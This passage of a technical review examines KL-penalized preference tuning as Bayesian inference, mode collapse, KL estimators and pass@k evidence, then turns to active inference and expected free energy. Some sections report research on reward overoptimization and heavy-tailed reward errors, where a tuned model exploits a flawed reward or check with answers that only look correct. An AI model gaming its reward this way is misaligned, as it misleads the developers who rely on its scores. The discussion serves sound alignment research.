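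π0(x) · exp(k · r(x)/β)

A KL penalty measured from the previous step's policy affects how fast training goes but not where it ends. In the three-answer example with β = 1, C has a probability of 0.34 after one step, 0.66 after two and 0.9999 after ten, by which point a Bayesian would have counted the same evidence ten times.

This account does help explain a result that Korbak and colleagues list as unexplained. In an earlier RLHF experiment, the expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. If the base model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, a tilt of strength k/β raises the expected reward by s²k/β and produces a divergence of s²k²/(2β²). The gain in reward is then s times the square root of twice the divergence, at every step. This explanation requires only repeated small tilts, so it has no bearing on whether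 a reward can count as evidence.

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun proposed in 2013 that a KL term can represent the effort of thinking. A decision-maker starts with default behaviour and has to process information to improve on it, and β is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of information. For example, a model that filters its own drafts so that it always answers C needs ten drafts per answer on average, and its KL divergence from the base model is log 10, or 2.30. Moving from the base model to C raises the expected reward by 1.5, which is less than the penalty of 2.30 at β = 1 but more than the penalty of 0.23 at β = 0.1. This interpretation suits a system that searches while it is answering. It fits a tuned network less well, because the training is already finished and the network needs the same computation per token for a rare word as for a common one.

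The penalty can also be insurance against a wrong reward. Rob Brekelmans and colleagues developed this view in *Your Policy Regularizer Is Secretly an Adversary* (2022). Imagine an opponent who, after seeing the model's policy, may subtract an amount Δ(x) from the reward of each text, where negative amounts are allowed, within a budget:

Σ π0(x) · exp(Δ(x)/β) ≤ 1

The lowest expected reward that the opponent can cause is E[r] − β · KL(q ‖ π0), which is the objective of preference tuning. Maximizing this objective therefore maximizes the guaranteed reward. In the three-answer example with β = 1, always answering C guarantees only −0.30, because the opponent can lower C's reward of 2 by 2.30. The guaranteed reward is 0.50 for the base model and 0.77 for the tilted distribution. Against the tilted distribution, the opponent's best move lowers C's reward by 1.23 and B's by 0.23 and raises A's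 by 0.77, so all three answers end up with a reward of 0.77.

The budget lets the opponent subtract more reward from texts that the base model rarely writes. At β = 1, the opponent can subtract at most 2.3 from an answer with a base probability of one in ten, but up to 9.2 from an answer with a probability of one in ten thousand. This matches a weakness of reward models, which are least reliable on text unlike their training data. β also represents the size of the errors that developers fear, which they could try to estimate, so a better reward model would justify a smaller β.

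The Bayesian, thinking-cost and insurance accounts all have the same optimum, so no measurement of the tuned model's answers could decide between them. Rosas and colleagues show a wider overlap by deriving KL-penalized control, control against a worst-case environment and risk-sensitive control from one equation with two adjustable parameters. This equivalence does not show which explanation is true, so someone who prefers the Bayesian account needs a reason beyond the formula, such as a reward that really is a log probability.

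### Whether a model should stay close to its base

Korbak also presented the Bayesian argument in a blog post for AI safety researchers, where commenters disagreed about whether the penalty is more than a convenience. One accepted the separation of modelling from inference but argued that the best action is not random, so a model should give the answer that looks best given its beliefs. In this commenter's view, someone who wants ten different attempts at a problem should reward diversity directly, for example by asking for a solution that assumes the previous attempts failed. The commenter saw staying close to web text as a shortcut, useful mainly because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up. Another commenter compared finding a good answer to finding the shortest path through a maze, where spreading probability over several paths gains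 nothing.

A commenter on the other side thought it very important for a tuned model to remain a conditional distribution of the original model. People may never be able to give good feedback on a goal such as telling the truth, and a model that optimizes poor feedback without restraint will find answers that only look true. If the aim is a model that predicts the world, staying close to the data is also part of that aim, and feedback only selects which prediction to read out.

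Korbak replied that web text may already be roughly in line with what people value, in which case the reward model needs to be accurate only for text that resembles web text. He added that a Bayesian should keep some prior rather than trust a reward model blindly. But doubt about a reward model calls for a prior over what people want, so this argument also has to assume that the base model's prior over what people write can serve as one.

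Much of the disagreement depends on how good the reward is. In the three-answer example, if the rewards are right, staying close to the base model at β = 1 lowers the expected reward from 2 to 1.06, and the only gain is variety. But suppose the reward model is wrong about C, and C's true value is −3. The expected true reward is then −3 for the pure maximizer, −0.65 for the tilted model and 0 for the base model. The penalty reduces the damage by an amount that depends on β, but doesn't prevent it, and being a posterior offers no protection in itself. If the rewards span a range R, tilting can multiply a text's probability by at most exp(R/β). With R = 2 and β = 1, a harmful text that the base model writes once in a million tries stays below 7.4 in a million. With β = 0.1, the limit on the multiplier is 485 million, so the bound no longer restricts how often the model writes that text.

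Even a substantial KL penalty may protect less than it seems to. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where the reference is a predictor of a trusted person's behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. A good predictor must stay uncertain about what the person would do in an unprecedented situation, so it gives some probability to many simple courses of action, including ones the person would never take. A capable agent can adopt one of these with only a modest KL divergence from the predictor. Base models are predictors of this kind, so a low divergence from one does not show that a person would have approved of the action.

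Korbak conceded part of the opposing case when a commenter asked about models that use search engines or talk with people. Such a model has to respond to events outside its own text, and arguably it should settle on the single best action in each situation. He attributed the remaining disagreement to differences in what people want from a language model. Staying close to the original distribution may be useful only as a means if they want a decision-maker, but he suggested that staying close to the knowledge and patterns of reasoning in human text may be valuable in itself if they want a source of knowledge and common sense.

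## How far trained models fall short of the ideal posterior

The tilted distribution is the exact optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, but real training may not reach it. Tuned models often give less varied answers than the formula predicts. In mode collapse, a tuned model's outputs concentrate on a few answers even though many others are as good. For example, the KL-penalized GPT-2 of Khalifa and colleagues mostly repeated two sentences.

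Mode collapse has at least three possible causes. The tilted distribution may itself be narrow, in which case a collapsed model is the correct solution. The network may be unable to represent the tilted distribution with any weights, which statisticians call misspecification. Or training may fail to find suitable weights even though they exist.

### When the target is already narrow

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) argues that under common settings the training target itself has little variety, so even perfect optimization would produce a collapsed model. In the tilted distribution, the ratio of two answers' probabilities is their ratio in the base model times exp(reward difference/β). If the base model gives two answers the same probability, a reward difference of 0.1 with β = 0.001 makes the higher-scoring one more than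 10⁴³ times as probable. Reward models rarely give two good answers exactly the same score, so at this β nearly all the probability goes to the top-scoring answer.

Answers with equal rewards keep the same probability ratio as in the base model at every β, so a correct proof that was rare relative to another correct proof stays equally rare relative to it. A rare answer becomes as probable as a common one only when its reward is higher by β times the log of the ratio of the common answer's base probability to its own. In the three-answer example, where A, B and C have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, B and C are equally probable at β ≈ 0.91. B is more probable than C at larger values of β and less probable at smaller ones.

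GX-Chen and colleagues use this condition to build a more varied target. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for what counts as a good answer. Among the good answers in each batch, it picks the one with the highest base probability as an anchor, z, and replaces the reward of every good answer y with

r(z) + β · log(π0(z) / π0(y))

The added term cancels the anchor's advantage in base probability, so all good answers are equally probable at the optimum. In the three-answer example with β = 1 and a threshold of 1, the term raises C's reward from 2 to 2.10. The optimum then gives A a probability of about 0.27 and B and C about 0.365 each.

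In one test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs collapsed onto a single number, while many of the MARA runs wrote both about equally often. A narrow target cannot fully explain the collapse, because with equal rewards the exact optimum would keep the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Most of the collapsed runs wrote only 1s, the more probable number in the base model, but any run that ended with only 2s had moved away from its target.

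MARA also did well on open-ended chat with a model of 1.7 billion parameters. Its two versions scored 1.45 and 1.60 on a reward model not used in training, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. They gave an average of 4.1 and 4.6 functionally distinct answers per question, compared with 4.0 for both GRPO and the base model. But a measure of variety in meaning was about 0.19 for all the tuned models, below the base model's 0.22. In a drug discovery task, MARA found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard algorithm, but MARA's molecules varied less in their larger structure.

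These gains come from departing from the Bayesian target. A posterior keeps the prior's ratios among answers that the evidence supports equally, so it is the wrong target for someone who wants equally good answers to be equally common. MARA is designed to remove those ratios.

### When the model cannot represent the target

Dymetman studied misspecification in a model small enough for exact calculation. The model generates sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. The check passes the nine sequences whose first and last tokens match, and the base model passes about 35% of the time. In the base model, the last token can depend on both earlier ones. The trained model is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. Its last token cannot depend directly on the first, so it cannot match the base model conditioned on passing.

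| β | Entropy of the trained model | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The trained model's entropy is about 3.1 when the penalty is strong. As the penalty weakens, the entropy drops below the filtered model's level of about 2.0 and keeps falling. Dymetman found the same pattern with eight randomly generated base models.

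A small β has this effect because even a slight gain in pass rate can then outweigh a larger KL divergence from the base model. In another of Dymetman's examples, a varied policy passes 93% of the time and nearly matches the filtered model, while a concentrated policy passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one answer. The concentrated policy's KL divergence is larger by 0.78, which lowers its score by 0.78β, but its higher pass rate adds 0.05. It therefore scores better whenever β is below about 0.064. Concentrated policies are also easy to learn. A model can repeat one valid text by learning a single token for each position, but to match the filtered model it must learn the right probabilities at every point where valid texts branch.

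Misspecification, to which Dymetman attributes the collapse, can explain only part of it. A bigram model that always passes can write at most three different sequences, because the second token has to determine the third and therefore also the first. Spreading its probability over three sequences, such as 000, 010 and 020, keeps the pass rate at 100% and gives a lower KL divergence from the base model than writing only 000, so it achieves a better objective at every β. Misspecification therefore accounts for the loss of six of the nine valid sequences, and the near-total loss of two more must come from the optimization.

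The bigram family also contains models that stay closer to the filtered model but pass less often. The one that minimizes KL(filtered ‖ q), the direction that favors coverage, passes only 39% of the time. A developer who needs valid answers might reasonably choose the collapsed model instead.

Large language models are far more flexible than bigram models but may face the same problem. The ideal probability of a token depends on how likely the finished text is to pass the check, which can be hard to compute even if the check itself is easy. Dymetman cites a result by Lin and colleagues that, for some base models and simple checks, no standard token-by-token model can match the filtered model.

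### When training misses a target within reach

To remove the misspecification, Dymetman let the last token of the trained model depend on both earlier tokens. This model can represent the filtered model exactly, yet training from the base model still collapsed when β was small. Early in training, the pressure to raise the pass rate was so strong that the model concentrated its probability on a few answers before it got near the target. Recovery is slow because the training signal for an answer shrinks with the answer's probability. Starting from the solution for a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially, so the outcome depended on the path training took as well as on the objective.

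Errors can also come from the code that computes the KL penalty. Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so programs estimate the divergence from answers that the model has just written. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimates. For each token, let ρ be its probability in the base model divided by its probability in the trained model. The K1 estimate is −log ρ, and the K3 estimate is ρ − 1 − log ρ, which varies less from sample to sample. Both give the correct divergence on average. Training, however, needs the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, and this depends on where the program puts the estimate:

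| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient on average, stable training | Zero gradient on average, often unstable training |
| K3 | Wrong gradient, training collapses | Wrong gradient, stable training |

When the K1 estimate of the KL divergence, log(π/π0), is in the loss, its gradient reflects how new weights change log(π/π0) for the answers already sampled, but not how they change which answers the model writes. This gradient averages to zero over the model's answers because their probabilities always sum to one, so the penalty adds noise to the updates but has no average effect on them, whatever the value of β.

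K3 in the loss is a popular choice with GRPO. As Shah and colleagues show, it penalizes the divergence in the opposite order, KL(base ‖ tuned), at each token. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for a penalty in this order:

p(x) = β · π0(x) / (Λ − r(x))

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. If each answer in the three-answer example is a single token, the optimum at β = 1 is 0.27 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.48 for C. The tilted distribution gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. A developer can therefore write down the usual objective and train toward a different distribution without noticing.

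The choice also affected performance. Shah and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with β = 0.05. Its scores were a relative 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the relative gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science questions.

### Evidence from repeated sampling

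For large models, researchers often measure variety by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while a tuned model solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. The tuned model has the higher average pass@1, 45% against 5%, but its average pass@100 is 50%, while the base model's is above 99%.

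Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models tuned with verifiable rewards did better on one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew to tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 hard questions it had answered correctly and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not explain the result.

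An exact optimum would not lose problems in this way, because with a yes-or-no reward, tilting raises the pass rate on every problem that the base model sometimes solves. Pass@k should therefore be at least as high as before at every k. Yue and colleagues trained their own runs without the KL penalty, but an exact optimum without the penalty would solve every such problem on the first attempt. A narrow target cannot be the cause either, because one correct answer is enough to pass. Much of the testing used problems outside the training set, which the formula does not cover, but in one run pass@256 fell on the training problems too, while pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. The likely causes are the limits of the network and the optimization, since all the problems share one set of weights and a change that helps with one can harm another.

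Other results in the same paper are closer to the Bayesian picture. For two competition problems, Yue and colleagues measured the probability of the tuned model's answers under the base model and found that these answers resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

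Later studies dispute the conclusion that reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* and three other papers report gains at large k:

- *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained a vision-language model to solve mazes. On the harder ones, the base model failed in all of up to 512 attempts, while the tuned model solved about 10% of mazes with two turns.
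- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model could not solve in 256 attempts became solvable, but as training continued, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains.
- *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a model with a trillion parameters. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing.
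- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 by giving the model a teacher's guidance on problems at or beyond its limit. Because the guidance adds information from outside the model, this fits the earlier finding about distillation.

Such gains are consistent with the Bayesian reading. A base model that fails 512 times may still have a small chance of success, which tilting can greatly increase. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the tilted distribution at β = 0.05 solves it 99.8% of the time. In practice, training has to find such an answer before it can reinforce it, or learn the skill from easier problems. The lost problems are harder to reconcile with a posterior, since conditioning on success should never make a solvable problem unsolvable.

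### Training on the filtered model directly

If the usual objective approaches the filtered model badly, a developer can choose a different measure of closeness. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, used a family of divergences with a parameter α. Near α = 0 the divergence is KL(filtered ‖ q), which favours coverage, and near α = 1 it behaves like ordinary reinforcement learning. In training, the weight of a correct answer depends on

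(p(x) / q(x))^(1−α)

where p is the filtered model and q the model in training. If q gives a correct answer only a tenth of the probability it should have, this factor is 5.6 at α = 0.25 but only 1.002 at α = 0.999. A low α therefore strengthens the correct answers that the model is neglecting, while a high α treats all correct answers almost equally.

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes mathematical proofs for Lean, a program that checks them automatically. They trained it on about 10,000 theorems and held back 200 for testing. GRPO without a KL penalty gave a much higher pass@1 than the starting model, but its pass@k had fallen below the starting model's by k = 16. On one theorem they examined closely, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof 16 times. Setting α to 0.25 gave the best pass@256 of all the methods and still improved pass@1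 considerably. With α close to 1, pass@1 matched that of standard reinforcement learning, and coverage was usually better.

A strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) also preserved coverage in these experiments. Yue and colleagues, however, had found that a weak penalty (β = 0.001) left pass@1 about the same as no penalty but made pass@128 much lower. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of β.

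Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the choice of divergence, while GX-Chen and colleagues attribute it to the target. The two accounts apply to different situations. If the network can represent the target and training finds it, both orders of the KL divergence have the same minimum, and only changing the target can add variety. If the network cannot represent the target, the order determines which part of the target is lost. Proof-writing is a good test of the divergence because correct proofs earn equal rewards and the filtered model keeps all of them, but Kruszewski and colleagues could not tell whether their gains came from a better optimum or a better path through training.

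### Training without a penalty

A model may stay fairly close to its starting point even when training has no KL penalty, and so no tilted distribution as its target. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning without a penalty to supervised fine-tuning on three language tasks and one robot task. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier skills, while the supervised models lost many of theirs. The amount of forgetting depended closely on KL(base ‖ tuned), measured on the new task. In the language experiments, this KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

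Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own answers. Supervised training can pull a model toward answers it would almost never have written. On-policy training adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already writes, so among the many ways to succeed at the task, it tends to find one close to the base model. To test this, they trained a model only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, and it stayed about as close to the base model as one trained with GRPO.

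They also prove that, for yes-or-no rewards, this kind of training converges to the successful policy closest to the base model. If the model can represent every distribution, that policy is the filtered model. The proof assumes that the available policies form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also available. Dymetman's bigram models break this assumption. One bigram model can always produce 000 and another can always produce 101, but none can produce each half the time, because the last digit would have to depend on the first, and a bigram model chooses each digit based only on the one before it. The policies that a neural network can represent generally don't form a convex set either.

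Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network to label images of even digits with any even digit and images of odd digits with any odd digit. Many distributions of answers were therefore fully correct, and the researchers could calculate which of them was closest to the original model. Supervised training on that distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. On-policy training therefore tends toward the filtered model but does not necessarily reach it, which is compatible with the repeated proofs that Kruszewski and colleagues observed. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test the largest models.

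### An accurate posterior for a faulty reward

Getting closer to the tilted distribution helps only if the reward is good enough. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton described overoptimization, in which a model moves too far from its base under a flawed reward and its true performance begins to fall even though it is still optimizing the reward. This finding supported using a KL penalty.

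*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the KL penalty can fail if the reward has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose the reward of a base model's answer exceeds t with probability 1/t². One answer in a trillion then has a reward above a million. A tuned model could write such an answer once in 100,000 times and otherwise behave exactly like the base model. Those answers have an average reward of two million, so the model's average reward would rise by about 20, but its KL divergence would be only about 0.00015. If the extreme rewards are errors, users would benefit very little from this increase. Rarer and more extreme answers would give an even larger increase with a smaller divergence. In this case Z, the sum that normalizes the tilted distribution, is infinite at every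 β, so there is no posterior to approximate.

Literal conditioning on high reward does not solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues considered an answer whose reward is its true value plus an independent error, and conditioned on the reward being very high. If the error has much heavier tails than the true value, the expected true value falls back to the base model's as the threshold rises, because a huge reward almost always comes from a huge error. If the error is light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit, stronger optimization can make the true value as high as one likes. This second result requires the error to be independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think that assumption is false in practice.

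The tested reward models appeared to be light-tailed. In a search for token sequences that one reward model scored unusually highly, the best were so improbable that writing one in 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Rewards cannot be unbounded because real texts have limited length, but a few extreme values could have a similar effect.

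Rewards of 0 and 1 prevent this failure, because no error can be larger than 1, but they don't prevent cheating. If 10% of the base model's passing answers only fool the check, then 10% of the filtered model's answers do too. A model that collapses onto a few passing answers could cheat always or never, depending on which answers it keeps.

### What survives as a description

The Bayesian reading describes the general direction of tuning fairly well. Reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of answers that were already plausible under the base model, and on-policy training tends to stay closer to the base model than supervised training on answers from other sources. It also remains useful to distinguish the target of training from how training approaches it. For example, MARA changes the target, while correcting a KL estimator changes how training approaches it.

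Trained models do not reliably keep the base model's ratios between equally rewarded answers, and they can lose the ability to solve problems that an exact posterior would still solve. If a tuned model gives one answer 97% of the time, this may reflect the reward, the limits of the network or the path that training took, so the figure can't be read as a degree of belief without further evidence. When developers omit the KL penalty or put the K3 estimator in the loss, the exact posterior is not even the optimum of training.

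## How active inference writes a goal as an expected observation

The Bayesian reading of preference tuning turns a reward into a probability distribution, whereas active inference starts with the distribution. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) gives the example of someone whose body temperature falls to 35°C. This temperature is improbable for a living person, so it is surprising in the technical sense, and the person acts to avoid such surprises, for instance by putting on a coat. The same distribution describes both the temperatures the person's body usually has and the temperatures the person wants it to have.

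A prior preference is a probability distribution over future observations that gives wanted outcomes high probability. Because the goal is a distribution, it also specifies how much more the agent wants one outcome than another. Da Costa and colleagues describe a preference as something the agent believes it is likely to work towards, and they compare the resulting skew in the agent's model to an optimism bias. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) likewise treats preferred outcomes as prior beliefs that constrain planning.

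### How an agent scores its plans

For each plan π, the agent predicts the hidden states s that the plan will lead to and the observations o that those states will produce. Let Q(o | π) be the predicted observations, P(o) the prior preference and P(o | s) the agent's model of how states produce observations. The expected free energy of the plan is

G(π) = KL(Q(o | π) ‖ P(o)) + E[H(P(o | s))]

The first term, called risk, measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. The second term, called ambiguity, is the average entropy (H) of the observation when the state is known. Ambiguity is high when one state can produce many different observations, as with a bathroom scale that shows a different weight each time the same person steps on it.

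The same score has another useful form. The risk equals −E[log P(o)] minus the entropy of the predicted observations, and grouping the two entropies gives

G(π) = −E[log P(o)] − [H(Q(o | π)) − E[H(P(o | s))]]

The first part represents the goal and is low when the plan leads to preferred observations. The part in square brackets is the expected information gain, which is the agent's total uncertainty about the next observation minus the uncertainty due only to noise. The difference is how much the agent expects to learn about the state from the observation. A plan therefore scores low when it serves the goal, provides information, or both. Some versions add a novelty term for what the agent would learn about how its environment works.

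The agent gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−G(π)), so a lower score makes a plan more probable. Many versions also multiply this by a habit prior, the probability of each plan before the agent considers its consequences. The usual argument for the rule is that an agent that keeps its surprise low must expect to go on doing so, so it considers itself unlikely to follow a plan with surprising results. Murray-Smith and colleagues picture the agent looking back from the end of each possible future to infer which actions probably led along the preferred path, and then carrying out those actions.

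### Warm and cold rooms

Suppose an agent reads a thermometer that shows either "warm" or "cold", and the agent's prior preference is 0.9 for "warm" and 0.1 for "cold". Plan A is to light a stove that works 80% of the time. Plan B is to wait for the sun, which has a 50% chance of warming the room. Plan C is to turn on a heater that always works. The thermometer is accurate in these three plans, so the ambiguity is zero. Plan D uses the same heater but a faulty thermometer, which shows "warm" only 80% of the time in a warm room.

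| Plan | Probability of reading "warm" | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy | Goal cost | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: old stove | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| B: wait for the sun | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| C: reliable heater | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| D: heater, faulty thermometer | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 |

The agent prefers A to C, although C always produces the wanted outcome. If it chooses among the first three plans, it gives A a probability of 39%, C 37% and B 24%. A precision parameter can sharpen the choice by multiplying every score. With a precision of 10, A's probability rises to 64% and C's falls to 35%.

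Matching a preference distribution is therefore different from maximizing a reward. *Active Inference with People* (2026) interprets the goal term as the expected value of a reward equal to log P(o). An agent that maximized this reward would choose C, which earns −0.11 on average, over A, which earns −0.54. The active inference agent treats a cold room one time in ten as part of its goal, so a stove that failed exactly that often would have a perfect score of zero. The second form of the score describes the same choice in terms of information. By lighting the stove, the agent learns whether it worked, and this information outweighs the lower expected reward, even if the agent has no further use for it.

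A designer who wants reliable heat has to set the preferred probability of warm close to 1. C scores better than A only when that probability is above about 0.92. At 0.99, A scores 0.43 and C scores 0.01, where lower is better.

Plan D leads to the same readings as A but scores much worse because of ambiguity. The variation in its readings comes from the thermometer, so the agent learns nothing about the room. The room is always warm under D, but this does not improve the score because the preference is about the readings.

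Information gain is more useful when the agent can act on what it learns. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) uses a T-shaped maze in which one of two arms holds a reward and a cue elsewhere in the maze indicates which. If both arms are equally likely to hold the reward, reading the cue has an information gain of log 2, or 0.69, so visiting it can score well even though the cue is not a reward. However, the standard score applies to fixed sequences of actions, as *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out. "Read the cue, then enter the arm it indicates" is not a fixed sequence, so an agent needs a richer kind of planning to evaluate it properly.

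### A separate goal or a biased model

Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, compare active inference with control as inference, the method that uses the optimality variable. They trace the main difference to where each one puts the goal. In control as inference, the agent's model of the world stays accurate, and the separate optimality variable carries the reward. Active inference adds no variable. It biases the model's own distribution over observations:

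p(o) ∝ exp(r(o))

The published formula has log p(o) on the left. This must be a slip, because only the version above makes the goal term equal to the expected reward, up to a constant. A preference of 0.9 for warm and 0.1 for cold means that the reward for warm is higher by log 9, or about 2.2.

With an optimality variable, an agent can represent cold as both likely and unwelcome. A single biased model has only one probability for cold, which has to express both how likely it is and how welcome it is. Millidge and colleagues describe this as the loss of a degree of freedom. Exploration also differs, because a goal in the prior over observations produces an information-gain term, while control as inference only encourages random variation in actions. If the bias is instead in P(o | s), the link from states to observations, active inference has the same objective as control as inference in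 a fully observed environment. With the usual biased prior and full observation, active inference becomes KL control, which Todorov and Kappen developed.

The loss is less severe in practice, because active inference agents usually have a second, unbiased distribution. In the warm-and-cold example, the agent knew that the stove failed 20% of the time, and it compared this accurate forecast with its preference. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) explicitly separate the forecast distribution, which is what the agent predicts, from the target distribution, which is what it wants. They argue that prior preferences are not part of the generative model, because that model already implies a different distribution over observations. Older papers often wrote both distributions as P(o), which made them easy to confuse.

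Champion and colleagues show that even when the forecast and the target are separate distributions, only some preferences over observations are possible if both share the same link from states to observations. For example, if the only thermometer is wrong 20% of the time in any room, the probability of reading "warm" can never exceed 0.8, so no preference over rooms can produce the preferred probability of 0.9.

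### Soft, hard and shaped preferences

In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) tested how the form of the preference affects behaviour. Their simulated agents had to get from the top left corner of a three-by-three grid to the bottom right, without knowing in advance what their moves would do. Of the 256 possible sequences of four moves, six led to the goal.

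A hard preference put almost all its probability on one tile, while a soft preference spread it according to distance from that tile. Shaped preferences used a different target for each step, marking out a route, while unshaped preferences used the final goal at every step. For each of the four combinations, Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents for 200 episodes.

All the agents with hard, shaped preferences reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onward. Those with soft, shaped preferences took longer to learn and still failed occasionally. Without shaping, success dropped sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, with at least 60% of agents reaching the goal in most later episodes. Here, soft preferences did slightly better than hard ones. Shaped agents succeeded more often but settled on one route, while unshaped agents discovered all six and learned more about the effects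 of their moves, which might help them if a route became blocked.

The simulations also revealed a flaw in the risk term. In the warm-and-cold example, a plan that the agent knows will end in a cold room has a risk of 2.30. If the agent doesn't know what a plan does and gives warm and cold equal probability, the risk is only 0.51, so the risk term favors a plan with an unknown outcome over one known to fail. In the grid, even a successful route had a high risk at the steps before the goal, because an unshaped preference favors the goal tile at every step and the agent knew it would be elsewhere until the end. As a result, some untried plans that did not reach the goal became more probable than plans that did.

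A second score, for how well each plan explained the agent's observations, penalized these untried plans but did not fully correct the error. The agents often succeeded anyway because they added up the probabilities of all plans that shared the same next move, rather than following the single most probable plan. Together, the six successful plans usually gave enough weight to moving right or down. The error also led to some useful exploration, since trying an unfamiliar plan taught the agent where it led. A grid of nine tiles is too simple to show how often the error would matter in larger problems, but its cause is a general property of the KL divergence.

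### Where the preferences come from

In these simulations, the researchers wrote the preferences themselves. A common objection to active inference is that it is supposed to do without rewards, yet someone still has to specify what the agent should want. Torresan and colleagues accept that specifying a preference distribution effectively means designing a reward function. Hard and soft preferences correspond to sparse and dense rewards, and shaping has a direct counterpart in reinforcement learning. Researchers building larger active inference systems often take the reward from a reinforcement learning benchmark and mark high-reward observations as preferred.

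Da Costa and colleagues derive preferences from physics instead. A system that persists over time tends to return to a characteristic range of states after a disturbance, and they identify the agent's preferences with the probability distribution over those states. Nobody has to specify a preference for a body temperature of 37°C, because bodies that did not return to it would not survive. This is a reasonable account of organisms, but it does not supply a goal for a mail-delivery robot that would persist equally well without delivering the mail.

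In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) acknowledges that preferences work much like a hand-written reward in practice, but says that a separately specified preference distribution is "not a deep feature" of active inference. In one formulation, the preference is the prediction that the agent's ordinary predictive model gives without information about which action the agent will take.

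When this is applied to the first three plans for warming the room, the designer no longer supplies the preference. If the agent considers A, B and C equally likely, it expects a warm room 77% of the time, and A has the lowest risk because it comes closest to that average. If the agent turns on the reliable heater nine times out of ten, it expects warmth 96.5% of the time, and C has the lowest risk. The goal now comes from the agent's habits, so explaining the goal requires explaining why the agent has those habits.

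### Whether the score follows from free energy

In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) raise a second objection. They argue that the score, expected free energy, is a different quantity from variational free energy applied to the future, although supporters of active inference often present the two as the same.

Variational free energy compares the agent's beliefs after an observation with its generative model. Millidge and colleagues apply the same comparison to observations the agent has not yet made, and call the result the free energy of the future. Expected free energy instead uses the agent's beliefs before the observation, which makes it equal to the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain. The curiosity of active inference agents therefore comes from the information gain term, which the definition of expected free energy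 adds and free energy alone does not require.

The difference reverses the choice in the warm-and-cold example. The free energy of the future is 0.54 for A, 1.20 for B and 0.11 for C, the same as the goal cost, so an agent that minimized it would choose C and turn on the reliable heater. The free energy of the future is also an upper bound on expected surprise, so reducing it limits surprise. Expected free energy is usually a lower bound, so a low value doesn't guarantee low surprise. Plan A, for example, has an expected free energy of only 0.04 but an expected surprise of 0.54 relative to the preferences.

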